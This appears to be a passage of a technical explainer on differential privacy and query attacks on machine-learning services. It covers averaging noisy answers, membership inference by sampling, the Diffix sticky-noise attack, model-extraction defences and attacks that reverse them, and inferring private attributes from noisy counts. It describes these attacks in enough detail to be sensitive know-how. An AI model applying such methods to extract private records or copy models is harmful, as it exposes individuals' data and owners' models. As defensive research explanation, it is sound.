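These figures assume that the service blocks identical queries or rarely receives them. Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that an attacker could otherwise average the answers and approach the original output. The calculation is easy because subtracting the logarithms of two released probabilities gives the difference between their noisy logits, divided by the temperature. Averaging this result over many repeats removes the noise and leaves the true difference between the logits, up to a constant factor.

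The noise may not provide most of the protection, even against a single query. When Forough and Haddadi varied their settings, changing the amount of noise affected the attacks only slightly, while raising the temperature, which flattens the model's confidences, affected them more. One of their attacks flags a record as a member if the model's confidence exceeds 0.9. On a dataset of film reviews with two classes, DynaNoise reduced this attack to exactly 50%, which is what happens if flattening pushes every confidence below the threshold. With two classes, flattening on its own doesn't change which records have the highest confidence, so an attacker who knew about it could lower the threshold.

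### Asking about slightly altered copies

An attacker can also use repeated queries to estimate scores that the service never releases. Suppose the hospital returns a diagnosis without a probability. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, showed that an attacker can estimate the probability by making many slightly altered copies of a record, asking for the label of each and counting how often each label comes back. If 93 of 100 copies get the same label, the attacker treats 0.93 as the model's confidence.

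This helps with membership inference because models tend to place their training records farther from the boundaries between classes, so small changes are less likely to alter the label the model gives a training record than the label it gives a new one. The attacker chooses the size of the changes by first practising on a shadow model, which the attacker trains on similar data.

Rahimian and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each record. For photographs, they added a little random noise to every pixel. For records of yes/no entries, such as the places a person has visited, they flipped each entry with a probability of 0.5% to 1.5%. They measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

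They also tested two defences, randomized response and private training. In randomized response, the service returns the true label with probability 0.75 and otherwise a random wrong one.

| Dataset | Attacker sees full scores | Labels only | Labels with randomized response | Labels with private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
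| Purchase100 (shopping histories) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Location (places visited) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

On the three datasets of yes/no records, the attack worked about as well with labels as with full scores. Without a defence, most of the gain came from the first 100 copies. On the Location data, the attack scored 0.80 with ten copies and 0.89 with either 100 or 1,000.

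Randomized response weakened the attack, but an attacker with more queries could remove much of the noise's effect. The Location data have 30 classes, so if a share f of the copies truly has a given label, the attacker sees that label on about 0.009 + 0.741f of them. The attacker can solve for f, and the remaining error shrinks as the number of copies grows. The attacker can also ask about each copy several times. With ten noisy answers about the same copy, the most common label is the true one more than 99.9% of the time. Rahimian and colleagues warn that an attacker can eventually remove this noise, but they tested randomized response only with 100 copies.

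Randomized response with 30 classes gives a weak formal guarantee even for a single answer, with an ε of ln 87, or about 4.5. Under basic composition, the total ε for 100 answers is about 450.

An earlier version of the work, *Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020), also tested Gaussian noise on the logits against ordinary attacks that see the model's scores. It used the most noise that kept at least 80% of the model's original accuracy. The noise protected well against these attacks, but ε was between about 500 and 10,000 even when the attacker asked about each record only once. Covering all the queries that one of the attacks makes raised ε to between a million and 100 million, which is too large to rule anything out. The noise protected the model because the attacks failed to exploit it, and Rahimian and colleagues warn that a service has to limit repeated queries about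 the same record.

Private training did better in the table, and extra queries can't average away its noise because the service adds it before the first query. But its ε was also very large, from about 100 on the Location data to about a billion on CIFAR-10, so these results are evidence about one attack and don't guarantee protection against others.

### Giving the same answer every time

A service can defeat plain averaging by returning the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same input. The simplest way is caching, which means storing each answer and reusing it. If the hospital first answers 0.83 for a certain description, it answers 0.83 every time.

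Repeating a cached answer causes no further privacy loss, because the service only copies a number it has already released, which is a form of post-processing. For that input, μ stays at 0.1, and the best guess about Alice is right 52% of the time, whether the attacker asks once or a million times.

The hospital could also compute the noise from the input and a secret key, using a pseudorandom function. To anyone without the key, the result looks like ordinary random noise, but the same input always produces the same value. This way, the hospital doesn't have to store any answers, and several servers can give consistent answers without sharing a cache. But anyone who steals the key can subtract the noise from every answer.

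The noise must differ from one input to the next. If the hospital added the same random number to every score, a user could subtract one answer from another and learn the exact difference between the two true scores.

The same problem arises when the model changes. Suppose the hospital adds Alice's record, retrains the model and keeps the old key. A user who asks about the same patient before and after the update might receive 0.83 and then 0.84. Both answers contain the same noise, so the user learns that the true score rose by exactly 0.01. The hospital therefore needs a new key for each version of the model, and it has to add the privacy loss from the new answers to the total.

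Fixed noise also has a drawback for honest users. About one input in 20 gets noise larger than 0.2 in either direction, and a doctor who asks again about a patient with one of these inputs gets the same misleading score.

### Why a cache doesn't stop near-duplicates

An attacker can get around a cache by changing the question slightly. A patient aged 54 and an otherwise identical patient aged 55 are different inputs, so they get different noise, although their true scores are probably almost equal. If a description has ten numerical fields, the attacker can create 1,024 versions by either keeping each field the same or raising it by the smallest possible step. Averaging the answers to 100 of them reduces the noise to 0.01 again, but adds a small error because the true scores differ slightly.

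The sampling attack works this way. Its random changes almost never produce the same copy twice, so a cache would hardly slow it down.

The composition bound treats near-duplicate queries like any other new queries, so 100 of them can add as much privacy loss as 100 uncached repeats of one query. A service with a cache can count distinct inputs instead of queries, but similar inputs still count separately.

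The hospital could round its inputs before computing a score, for example age to the nearest ten years. This makes near-duplicates rarer but discards information the model may need. Rounding also doesn't help with a new question about a truly different patient, which needs its own noise and adds its own privacy loss.

### Sticky noise in Diffix

The commercial product Diffix shows what can go wrong with fixed noise. Researchers at Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems developed it as an alternative to differential privacy, and its makers said that analysts could ask unlimited questions and receive answers with little noise. Diffix sits between an analyst and a database and adds noise to each count. Its designers called the noise sticky because the same question always gets the same noise. They designed it this way so that an attacker couldn't average the noise away by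 repeating a question.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) describes how Diffix chooses its noise. For each condition in a question, such as "age = 27", Diffix adds two random numbers to the answer. It computes one from a secret value and the text of the condition, and the other from those plus the identities of everyone the question selects. Diffix also refuses to answer questions that select only a few people.

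Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether Bob has HIV, and knows his ZIP code and that he is the only 27-year-old man living there. The attacker asks how many 27-year-old men don't have HIV, and then how many of them live outside Bob's ZIP code. If Bob has HIV, neither query counts him, so both select the same people. If he doesn't, only the first query counts him.

The attacker subtracts the second answer from the first. The random numbers that depend only on the text of the shared conditions always cancel. If both questions select the same people, the numbers that depend on those people cancel too, and the difference has a variance of 2, which comes from the extra condition about the ZIP code. If only one question selects Bob, those numbers do not cancel, and the variance is 8. The attacker can therefore infer Bob's HIV status from the noise.

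One difference is not enough to be sure whether Bob has HIV, and because the noise is sticky, asking the same questions again gives the same answers. But the attacker can add a condition that doesn't change who matches, such as "age is at least 15" in a question about 27-year-olds. Diffix treats this as a new question and draws new noise. If Bob has HIV, the difference between the two answers stays the same whichever such condition the attacker adds, apart from rounding, and if he doesn't, it varies.

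Gadotti and colleagues tested this attack on their own implementation of the published design, using four datasets. The attack first checks whether it is likely to work on each person, and it classified at least 95% of the people with suitable records as vulnerable. It inferred the secret correctly for 91% to 97% of these people, depending on the dataset, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version designed to use fewer queries never needed more than 32 and was right 92% of the time, but it could target only 55% of the people.

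Diffix's makers replied to an earlier, weaker version of the attack that real datasets rarely met its conditions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the version above, which checks whether its conditions hold.

Redundant conditions are hard to filter out because Diffix accepts a rich query language, which allows many ways to write a condition that has no effect. A filter that tests conditions on the real data would also leak information. If it always removed "age is not 15", for example, an analyst could conclude that the database contains no 15-year-olds.

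The attack relied on two features of Diffix. The noise depended on the private data, which the hospital can avoid by computing its noise only from the input and the key. Rewording a question also produced new noise, and Diffix didn't count the new answers toward any limit on total privacy loss. The hospital can't stop rewording from producing new noise, because it can't recognise every pair of inputs that amount to the same question, so it has to count each distinct input as a new release.

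### Distortion without randomness

A service that wants to prevent copying, rather than protect individual records, can do without random noise. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) proposes a fixed distortion for image classifiers. The service uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's to estimate which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy trained on them. It then makes those changes, stopping before they alter the most likely class. The same image always gets the same answer, so the copier learns nothing new by repeating a query.

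In the tests, the attacker sent each training image once and trained a model on the returned probabilities. The copy's accuracy fell from 47% to 30% on CIFAR-100 and from 81% to 52% on CIFAR-10. The original classifier's accuracy didn't change.

However, the copier can ignore the probabilities and train only on the most likely class, which the defence never changes. Copies trained this way reached 47% and 82%, about the same as copies trained on the undistorted probabilities. So the defence makes the probabilities useless to a copier but doesn't prevent copying.

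Ullah and Khojasteh also tried a variant that does affect the labels. It lifts the limit for a random 10% of images, so the service gives the wrong class for some of them. They fix this random choice for each image, because a copier could otherwise repeat the query and take the majority answer. On CIFAR-100, the variant cut the accuracy of a copy trained on labels from 47% to 38.5%, but it also lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. If the random choice depends on the exact pixels, a copier may still get around the defence by submitting several slightly altered versions of an image. Each version would get a new draw, and a majority vote could often recover the right class.

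Fixed distortion like this is not differentially private, because it involves no randomness. An attacker might also learn to predict the distortion and subtract it. Ullah and Khojasteh leave a formal analysis of this attack to future work.

### What repetition costs the attacker

Even when repetition works, it takes queries that the attacker could use to learn other scores. With 10,000 answers, each with fresh noise, an attacker can learn one score to within about 0.001, 100 scores to within about 0.01, or 10,000 scores to within about 0.1.

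To find out whether Alice is in the data, the attacker should use every query on the input whose score her record shifts most. Her μ depends on the sum of the squared shifts, so a query on any other input adds less. If the hospital caches its answers, the attacker has to find many different inputs that her record influences, and some of them will be less revealing.

Someone who wants to copy the model usually learns more by querying different inputs than by repeating the same ones. A hundred precise scores describe only 100 patients, and a learning algorithm can reduce the noise by combining answers to different inputs. *CREDIT* (2026) finds that repeating queries leaves the attacker with fewer distinct inputs.

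But distinct inputs can also be scarce. A copier with 10,000 queries and only 100 realistic patient descriptions will mostly have to repeat the descriptions or invent variations. For defences against copying a language model, Libon and colleagues (2026) separate the attacker's query budget from the data budget and show that how effective a defence is judged to be depends on both. A defence that looks strong against an attacker with few queries may therefore fail against one with the same data and many more queries.

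## Why does training a model on the answers beat averaging them?

Averaging uses each answer to learn about one input, while a learning algorithm uses each answer to learn about many, because it assumes that similar or related inputs have related scores. Averaging near-duplicates to get around a cache relies on the same assumption, but a learning algorithm doesn't need the inputs to be almost identical.

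Ordinary training combines the answers without any special step for removing noise. A typical method searches for the candidate model whose predictions have the smallest average squared distance from the answers. Write f(x) for the victim's true score, g(x) for the candidate's prediction and y for the noisy answer. If the noise has mean zero and variance σ², whatever the query, the average of (y − g(x))² is

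(f(x) − g(x))² + σ².

On average, the noise adds the same σ² to every candidate model's squared error, so the candidate closest to the victim still has the lowest error. Noise hurts the attacker only when a worse candidate fits the noisy answers better by chance, which becomes rarer as the attacker collects more answers.

### A linear victim with ten features

Suppose the hospital's score is a weighted sum of ten patient features, and the attacker wants the ten weights. Without noise, ten queries are enough, because ten equations determine ten unknowns. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the attacker can send 1,000 different patient descriptions and fit the weights by least squares.

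Each fitted score is then a combination of all 1,000 answers. Let hᵢ be the weight that the i-th answer has in its own fitted score. In least squares, the variance of that fitted score is σ²hᵢ, and the values hᵢ always add up to the number of features, d. The mean squared error over the n queries is therefore

σ²d/n = 0.01 × 10/1,000 = 10^-4,

which means a typical error of 0.01. On average, each fitted score is as accurate as the mean of n/d = 100 answers to the same question.

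An attacker who averaged answers would need 100 queries per description to reach the same accuracy, or 100,000 for all 1,000. The regression also predicts scores for patients the attacker never asked about, with nearly the same accuracy if they resemble the queried ones.

Training helps less when there are more features. With 1,000 queries, the typical error is about 0.03 for 100 features but 0.1 for 1,000 features, which is no better than the raw answers. The attacker also has to be right about the form of the model. If the hospital's true score isn't linear, a linear copy will still have some error however many queries the attacker makes.

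### When the attacker knows less about the model

A more cautious attacker might assume only that similar patients have similar scores. The k-nearest-neighbour method works this way: it predicts a patient's score by averaging the answers for the k most similar patients in the attacker's collection. Suppose the true score changes by at most L times the distance between two patients. With n random queries spread over d features, the k-th nearest patient is at a distance of roughly (k/n)^(1/d), so the squared error is about

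σ²/k + L²(k/n)^(2/d).

The first term is the noise left after averaging, and the second comes from averaging patients whose true scores differ. A larger k reduces the first and increases the second. The best k makes them about equal, and the squared error is then proportional to n^(−2/(d+2)).

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) prove in *Model Privacy* that, if the noise is independent, no learning algorithm or choice of queries can beat this rate for every function of this kind. The rate is slow when there are many features. To halve the typical error, the attacker needs eight times as many queries with one feature, 16 times with two and 4,096 times with ten. A linear regression needs only four times as many, whatever the number of features.

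With ten features, most patients are far from any that the attacker has asked about, which is a bigger problem for the attacker than noise. Even if the service added no noise, halving the error would take about 1,024 times as many queries.

Attackers who train neural networks usually do much better than these worst cases. They often start from a public model that already represents text or images well, so they need the victim's answers only to learn what that model doesn't already capture.

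### Learning from flipped labels

Some services return a label instead of a score, and sometimes return the wrong one at random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much this slows a learner. In their model, each example has one of two labels, and the source flips the correct label with probability η, independently for each example. The flip rate η must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

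Their learner picks, from a fixed list of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest examples. Consider a rule that is wrong on a share e of all inputs. It disagrees with the reported label when the rule is wrong and the label is correct, or when the rule is right and the label is flipped. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

The correct rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees more often. The label flips shrink the gap between a bad rule and the correct one from e to e(1 − 2η), but they don't change which rule is best. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as preserving the expected ordering of the hypotheses.

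Detecting a gap of size s between two frequencies takes about 1/s² examples, so the flips multiply the required number by

1/(1 − 2η)².

At a flip rate of 10%, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples as it would without noise. The factor rises to 4 at a flip rate of 25% and to 25 at 40%. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that contains the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid it, even one that runs on a quantum computer.

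The size of the candidate list matters much less. With N candidate rules, Angluin and Laird's argument shows that

2 ln(2N/q) / (t²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough to find a rule that is wrong on at most a share t of inputs, except with probability q. With a million candidates, a flip rate of 25%, t = 0.1 and q = 0.05, this comes to about 14,000 examples. A million times as many candidates would need less than twice as many examples, because every example tests all the rules at once.

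The learner doesn't need to know the flip rate η in advance, because the disagreement rate of the best rule is an estimate of it. Angluin and Laird use this estimate in a procedure that finds a safe upper limit on η. Computing time can be a greater obstacle. They prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard even for some very simple families of rules, although they give a fast method for one important family.

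If the hospital returns a yes/no diagnosis, it can make each answer ε-differentially private on its own by flipping the label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, this probability is 27%, and a copier needs about 4.7 times as many queries as without noise. At ε = 0.1, it is 47.5%, and the copier needs about 400 times as many. But at that setting, a doctor who asks once gets the wrong diagnosis almost half the time, so a copier who makes enough queries ends up with a better diagnostic tool than the hospital's honest users have.

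The flip rate may also vary between inputs, which can lead the learner to choose the wrong rule. In an example from Angluin and Laird, adapted here to the hospital, 10% of patients are type A, 90% are type B, and the correct diagnosis for both is "yes". The service flips 60% of the labels for type A and 48% for type B, so it flips 49.2% overall. The rule "yes only for type B" disagrees with 47.2% of the answers, so the learner chooses it over the correct rule. This happens only because the service flips more than half of the labels for type A. If the flip rate is below one half for every input, the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements.

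Diochnos shows that if chance decides which labels an adversary may change, learning is no harder than under random flips, even when the adversary chooses the flips cleverly. An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt can do far more damage with a modest budget. Some defences also choose where to add noise, concentrating it near the boundary between two classes.

### Noise designed to mislead a learner

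Wang and colleagues develop a general theory of how a service can resist having its model copied. They use "privacy" to mean keeping the model secret, so their guarantee doesn't cover individual training records. The attacker sends n queries and trains a copy on the answers. Each answer is the true score plus a perturbation that the service chooses.

Wang and colleagues measure a defence by its utility loss and its privacy level. The utility loss is the average squared difference between the true answer and the one an honest user receives. The privacy level is the expected squared difference between the attacker's copy and the victim model, when the attacker uses the best available query strategy and learning algorithm and the victim is the hardest function in a given class to copy. A service could achieve a high privacy level by returning pure noise, so they compare defences only at the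 same utility loss.

In the linear example with 1,000 queries, independent noise of 0.1 causes honest users a utility loss of 0.01, which is 100 times the copy's squared error of 0.0001. Adding 0.1 to every answer causes the same utility loss, but a learner reproduces the shift along with the model, so the copy's squared error is also 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that, against a nearest-neighbour attacker, no defence can improve on such a constant shift by more than a constant factor.

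The constant shift shows why correlated errors are harder to remove, but it is a weak defence in practice. An attacker who learns the true score of a single patient can calculate the shift and subtract it from every answer. Someone who wants to sell a rival service may be satisfied with a copy that gives the same shifted answers as the original.

Wang and colleagues also analyse random noise with long-range correlation, in which the errors of two answers j queries apart have a correlation of about j^(−γ), for some γ between 0 and 1. The variance of an average of n such answers falls in proportion to n^(−γ), compared with 1/n for independent noise. With γ = 0.5, 100 times as many answers reduce the variance only tenfold.

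For victims whose scores change smoothly, the copy's squared error under this noise is proportional to

n^(−2/(d+2)) + n^(−γ).

The term that shrinks more slowly dominates in the long run. With ten features, the first term falls as n^(−1/6), so the correlation makes a lasting difference only if γ is below 1/6. At γ = 0.1, the attacker needs about a million times as many queries to halve the typical error, compared with 4,096 times as many under independent noise.

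If the service sees all the queries before it answers any, it can sort them by value and give similar inputs strongly correlated errors, so that averaging over neighbours removes little of the error. Wang and colleagues work this out for one feature and evenly spaced queries. With γ = 0.5, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many queries when the service sorts them first. It takes 16 times as many if the service has to correlate the noise in order of arrival and the attacker sends the queries in random order, and eight times as many if the noise is independent.

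An attacker who sends queries one at a time and demands immediate answers therefore limits the service to the weaker form. Online services like the hospital's normally answer queries this way. Wang and colleagues leave open what the best attack and defence are for one-at-a-time queries.

Correlated noise can also conflict with differential privacy. Shared noise cancels when an attacker subtracts one answer from another. If Alice's record affects only one of those answers, the difference reveals much more about her than two answers with independent noise would.

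### Defences tailored to one attacker

The strongest defences in *Model Privacy* assume the service knows how the attacker will learn. One of them, Order Disguise, targets an attacker who fits a polynomial and lets a statistical criterion choose its degree. The service adds a perturbation shaped like a higher-degree polynomial, so the criterion selects too high a degree and the attacker's copy makes large errors away from the queried points. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the copy's squared error to the utility loss can grow without limit as the number of queries increases. Under independent noise, the copy's error shrinks to zero.

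The experiments used a simple quadratic function with 20 to 500 queries, and each setting was repeated 100 times. The perturbations were about as large as the signal. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy, and independent noise barely helped. Long-range correlated noise worked somewhat better, and a constant shift worked better still. Only Order Disguise made the copy less accurate than the answers that honest users received.

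In a second simulation, only 15 of the 40 features affected the score, and the attacker had 50 queries and used methods that select the relevant features automatically. The best defence distorted the answers so that the irrelevant features seemed to explain them, which caused the attacker's methods to select the wrong features.

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect a hate-speech detector, a language model trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The attacker put a small neural network on top of a public sentence model and trained it on 1,000 to 5,000 of the detector's answers. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a copy with 85% accuracy. If each query and each human label cost one cent, the attacker would pay about $10 for 90% of the original's performance, while the owner would have paid more than $1,000 for the labels.

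Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities or making confident answers less confident hardly hindered the attacker. A defence called Misleading Shift worked much better. It raises the score of the most common class among the queries by the same amount in every answer. The attacker's copy of the model then assigned nearly every comment to one class, and its F1 score, which measures how well it finds the rarer class, was close to zero.

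However, this attacker trained on the answers without correcting them. With two classes, the shift doesn't change the order of the comments, so a more toxic comment still gets a higher score. An attacker with a few labelled comments could move the cut-off between the classes and undo much of the damage.

### Attackers that undo the distortion

Many defences against copying distort outputs systematically instead of adding random noise. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes their aim as a perturbation that greatly degrades the copy but barely affects legitimate users. But an attacker who knows the rule behind a distortion may be able to reverse it. For example, if the hospital always returned the square of the true score, a user could take the square root.

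Some distortions map several true answers to the same released one. The attacker's best estimate by squared error, called the Bayes estimator, is then the average of all the true answers that could have produced the released answer, weighted by how likely each one is. An attacker who can run the defence on their own computer can approximate it by distorting many made-up predictions, storing each with its distorted version, and averaging the predictions whose distorted versions resemble what the service returned.

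In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on four image classifiers. They also tested D-DAE, an earlier attack in which the attacker trains small models, distorts their outputs with the suspected defence, and trains a network to recover the clean outputs. In both attacks, the attacker then trains a copy of the classifier on the recovered predictions.

The table shows the accuracy of copies of a classifier for 200 bird species. The original classifier was right 82.2% of the time, and the attacker had 50,000 queries. Most of the defences had to keep the most likely class unchanged and could change the probabilities by a total of at most about 1.

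| Defence | Copy trained on the answers as received | After D-DAE | After the Bayes-estimator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid (bends the probabilities) | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Maximizing angular deviation (misdirects the copy's training) | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation (false answers to unusual inputs) | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
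| Rounding to one decimal place | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| ModelGuard-W (worst distortion for a copier who trusts it) | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S (groups similar predictions) | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

In the last column, recovery seems to defeat four of the six defences almost completely. But the Bayes-estimator attack had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues drew the made-up predictions only from near each true prediction, which is what the attacker is trying to find. D-DAE had no such help, and on this dataset it improved the copy against only two defences. It did better on Caltech256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, where it raised the accuracy of copies made against the maximizing angular deviation defence from 66% to 80%, close to the 83% of a copy of an undefended model.

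Independent random noise, by contrast, follows no rule that the attacker could reverse. Suppose the true scores of the hospital's patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Bayes estimator then moves each noisy answer a fifth of the way towards the average patient's score, which reduces the mean squared error only from 0.01 to 0.008. Tang and colleagues leave randomised defences out of their analysis because their attacker can make unlimited queries and so average the noise away.

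### Recovering long answers

A single answer can also contain enough numbers for an attacker to remove noise from it. An encoder is a model that turns an image into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, which customers use as input for their own classifiers. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that recovers the original vectors when an encoder's owner disguises them.

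The attacker first trains 128 encoders on public images and applies several known defences to their outputs. For each defence, the attacker trains a classifier to recognise its traces and a second network to restore the clean vector. During the attack, the attacker runs the classifiers on each vector from the victim, restores the vector with the network for the most likely defence, and trains the copy on the result.

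Ren and colleagues added this step to three existing attacks and measured how well classifiers built on the copied encoder performed. The table shows the results for one of the attacks, StolenEncoder.

| Dataset | Defence | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gaussian noise | 83.6% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | Rounding | 85.5% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 62.3% | 78.6% |
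| CIFAR-10 | Rounding | 64.6% | 77.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Gaussian noise | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| SVHN | Rounding | 60.9% | 70.1% |

The largest gain was 24.6 percentage points, for a different attack on an MNIST encoder defended with both rounding and noise. Recovery also helped against a defence the attacker had not trained for. With networks trained only on rounding and on a defence that deletes small entries, StolenEncoder's accuracy against Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.7% to 71.2%.

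A network can remove random noise from a vector it sees only once, probably because the entries of a feature vector are related to each other. The network can therefore use some entries to correct others, much as a regression uses some patients' answers to correct others. An attacker can't do this with the hospital's single score.

Training the recovery networks took about four to nine hours per dataset on two consumer graphics cards, and an attacker can reuse them against other victims. But Ren and colleagues did not test defences with a differential-privacy guarantee, because they found no public implementations. They used Gaussian noise with a fixed variance of 0.2 and did not match it to the influence of any training record.

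### Distortions that no one can reverse

A service can prevent full recovery by discarding information. Tang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of any recovery method. This limit rises with the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the true prediction after seeing the released one. ModelGuard-S is designed to maximize this uncertainty without distorting the answer too much.

For each class, the service keeps a list of predictions it has already released. When a new prediction arrives, the service returns the first one on the list that is close enough. If none is, it adds the new prediction to the list and returns it unchanged. The service therefore returns the same answer for many different predictions, and the attacker can't tell them apart.

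The rule has to pick the first suitable entry rather than the nearest. Otherwise, the answer to a repeated query could change as the list grew, and the attacker could tell that the true prediction lay between two entries. Tang and colleagues tried the nearest-entry version and sent all 50,000 queries twice. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the old and new answers reduced the attacker's error on those queries from 0.30 to 0.19.

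ModelGuard-S held up best of the defences that kept the probabilities reasonably accurate. It reduced the best copy of the bird classifier from 71% to 56%, but the best copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier only from 88% to 85%. It helps less when there are few classes because the service always returns the most likely class correctly, and with CIFAR-10's ten classes those labels are enough to train a good copy. ModelGuard-S uses no randomness and releases some predictions exactly, so it gives no differential-privacy guarantee for the training records.

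In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the distortion depend on the user's earlier queries. The service measures how close each query is to the centre of its class, where they found examples to be most useful for training, and tracks how much of that central region the queries have covered. Once coverage passes a threshold, the service begins to falsify its answers. It uses its own small models to predict what the attacker's copy would currently answer, then returns probabilities that push the copy's next training step in the opposite direction.

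On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers as given from 87% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. But the copy reached 81% when the attacker kept only the most likely class from each answer, and 84% with the Bayes-estimator attack. The defence also reduced the victim model's own accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%.

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise through a standard differential-privacy mechanism, with ε set to 1. The copy reached 66% when trained on the noisy probabilities, 84% when trained on only the labels, and 86% after the best recovery attack. The victim's accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that the noise didn't change the most likely class. A privacy guarantee for the training records would have to cover this class too, because a single record can change it.

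Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is limited when an attacker can recover the correct class. A service could falsify the class as well, but then honest users would receive wrong answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that stronger perturbation generally harms honest users, which makes these defences hard to deploy where answer quality matters.

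## Does a trained attacker break the guarantee or only use it up?

A trained attacker can use up the guarantee but can't break it. Training a model on released answers is a form of post-processing, so it can't extract more about Alice than the theory allows, even though learning algorithms recover the hospital's scores more accurately than averaging does.

The proof is short. Let M(D) be the full list of k answers that the service releases from the training set D, and suppose that a composition rule makes this list (ε, δ)-differentially private. Let C be the attacker's whole procedure, which trains a classifier on the list and then outputs "in" or "out". If we fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, C is an ordinary function, and some set S of answer lists leads it to output "in". Therefore

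Pr[C(M(D)) = "in"] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[C(M(D′)) = "in"] + δ.

This holds for every setting of the random choices, so it also holds on average over them. It doesn't matter how large the classifier is or how much computing power and outside data the attacker has, unless the outside data also come from the private records. The composition rules cover adaptive queries, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker uses a half-trained model to choose the next query.

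So after 100 of the hospital's answers, no classifier can guess correctly more than 69% of the time whether Alice's record is in the data. An attacker who reaches 65% hasn't disproved the 52% limit, which applies only to a single answer. After 10,000 answers, the limit is almost 100%, so the guarantee still holds but no longer protects Alice.

Published privacy figures are easy to misread this way. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five systems that let a language model look up private documents while answering questions. Three of them report ε per answer, with values between 1 and 40, and give no bound for a series of answers. At ε = 10 and δ = 10^-4 per answer, 100 answers have a total ε of 1,000 under basic composition. The exact composition theorem lowers this total by less than 0.0001 because, at such a large ε, an answer can point to the truth more than 99.99% of the time,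 leaving almost no contrary evidence to offset the rest.

The bound also covers only the records and outputs that the service included in its privacy accounting. If Alice had five records in five of the hospital's 100 groups, together they could move each score by 0.05, and an attacker with 100 answers could be right 99% of the time. Zhang points out that a service that shows its source documents next to its answers has no useful guarantee for those documents. The service could never display a document that was missing from its collection, so the guarantee would require the probability of displaying that document to be at most δ when it is in the collection, however large ε is.

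### Predicting secrets of people who aren't in the data

An attacker who trains a model can also learn facts that differential privacy is not meant to hide. Cormode's *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) showed how to predict people's private attributes from differentially private counts. The attacker knows ordinary facts about a person, such as age group, sex and education, and wants to learn a sensitive one, such as income.

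The attack uses a Naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest learning algorithms. For each possible value s of the sensitive attribute, it multiplies the share of people who have s by the share of those people who match each known fact. It then predicts the value with the largest product. It needs only the total number of people, the number with each sensitive value, and the number with each combination of a sensitive value and one other attribute value. With 100 possible sensitive values and three other attributes of ten values each, that is 1 + 100 + 3,000 = 3,101 counts.

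Each person appears in only a few of the counts, much as they would appear in only one bar of a histogram, so answering these queries causes less privacy loss than it might seem. Cormode's attacker requests every count except the totals in one batch, then computes the totals from those counts. With m known attributes, adding one person changes m counts by 1 each, so Laplace noise with scale b = m/ε gives the whole batch ε-differential privacy.

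This noise is enough to hide one person but not a pattern across thousands of people. With five attributes and ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 7, an error of 0.7% for a group of 1,000 people. If the data holder collects 100 times as many records, the group grows to 100,000 people and the error falls to 0.007%, while each person is as well hidden as before.

Cormode tested the attack on two surveys, one of about 31,000 adults and one of about 10,000 internet users. The classifier became less accurate only gradually as ε fell, and it still did better than trivial guessing at ε = 0.01. Some of its predictions had more than 80% confidence, and up to 85% of those were correct.

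| Survey and secret | Possible values | People with the most common value | People for whom the classifier was over 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, occupation | 14 | 13% | about 1% |
| Adults, marital status | 7 | 45% | 25% |
| Internet users, income | 9 | 18% | 3% |
| Internet users, occupation | 5 | 23% | 17% |

On the adult survey, Cormode also tested the classifier on people whose records he had left out of the counts, and it was about as accurate for them. Alice therefore can't protect herself from this attack by refusing to take part.

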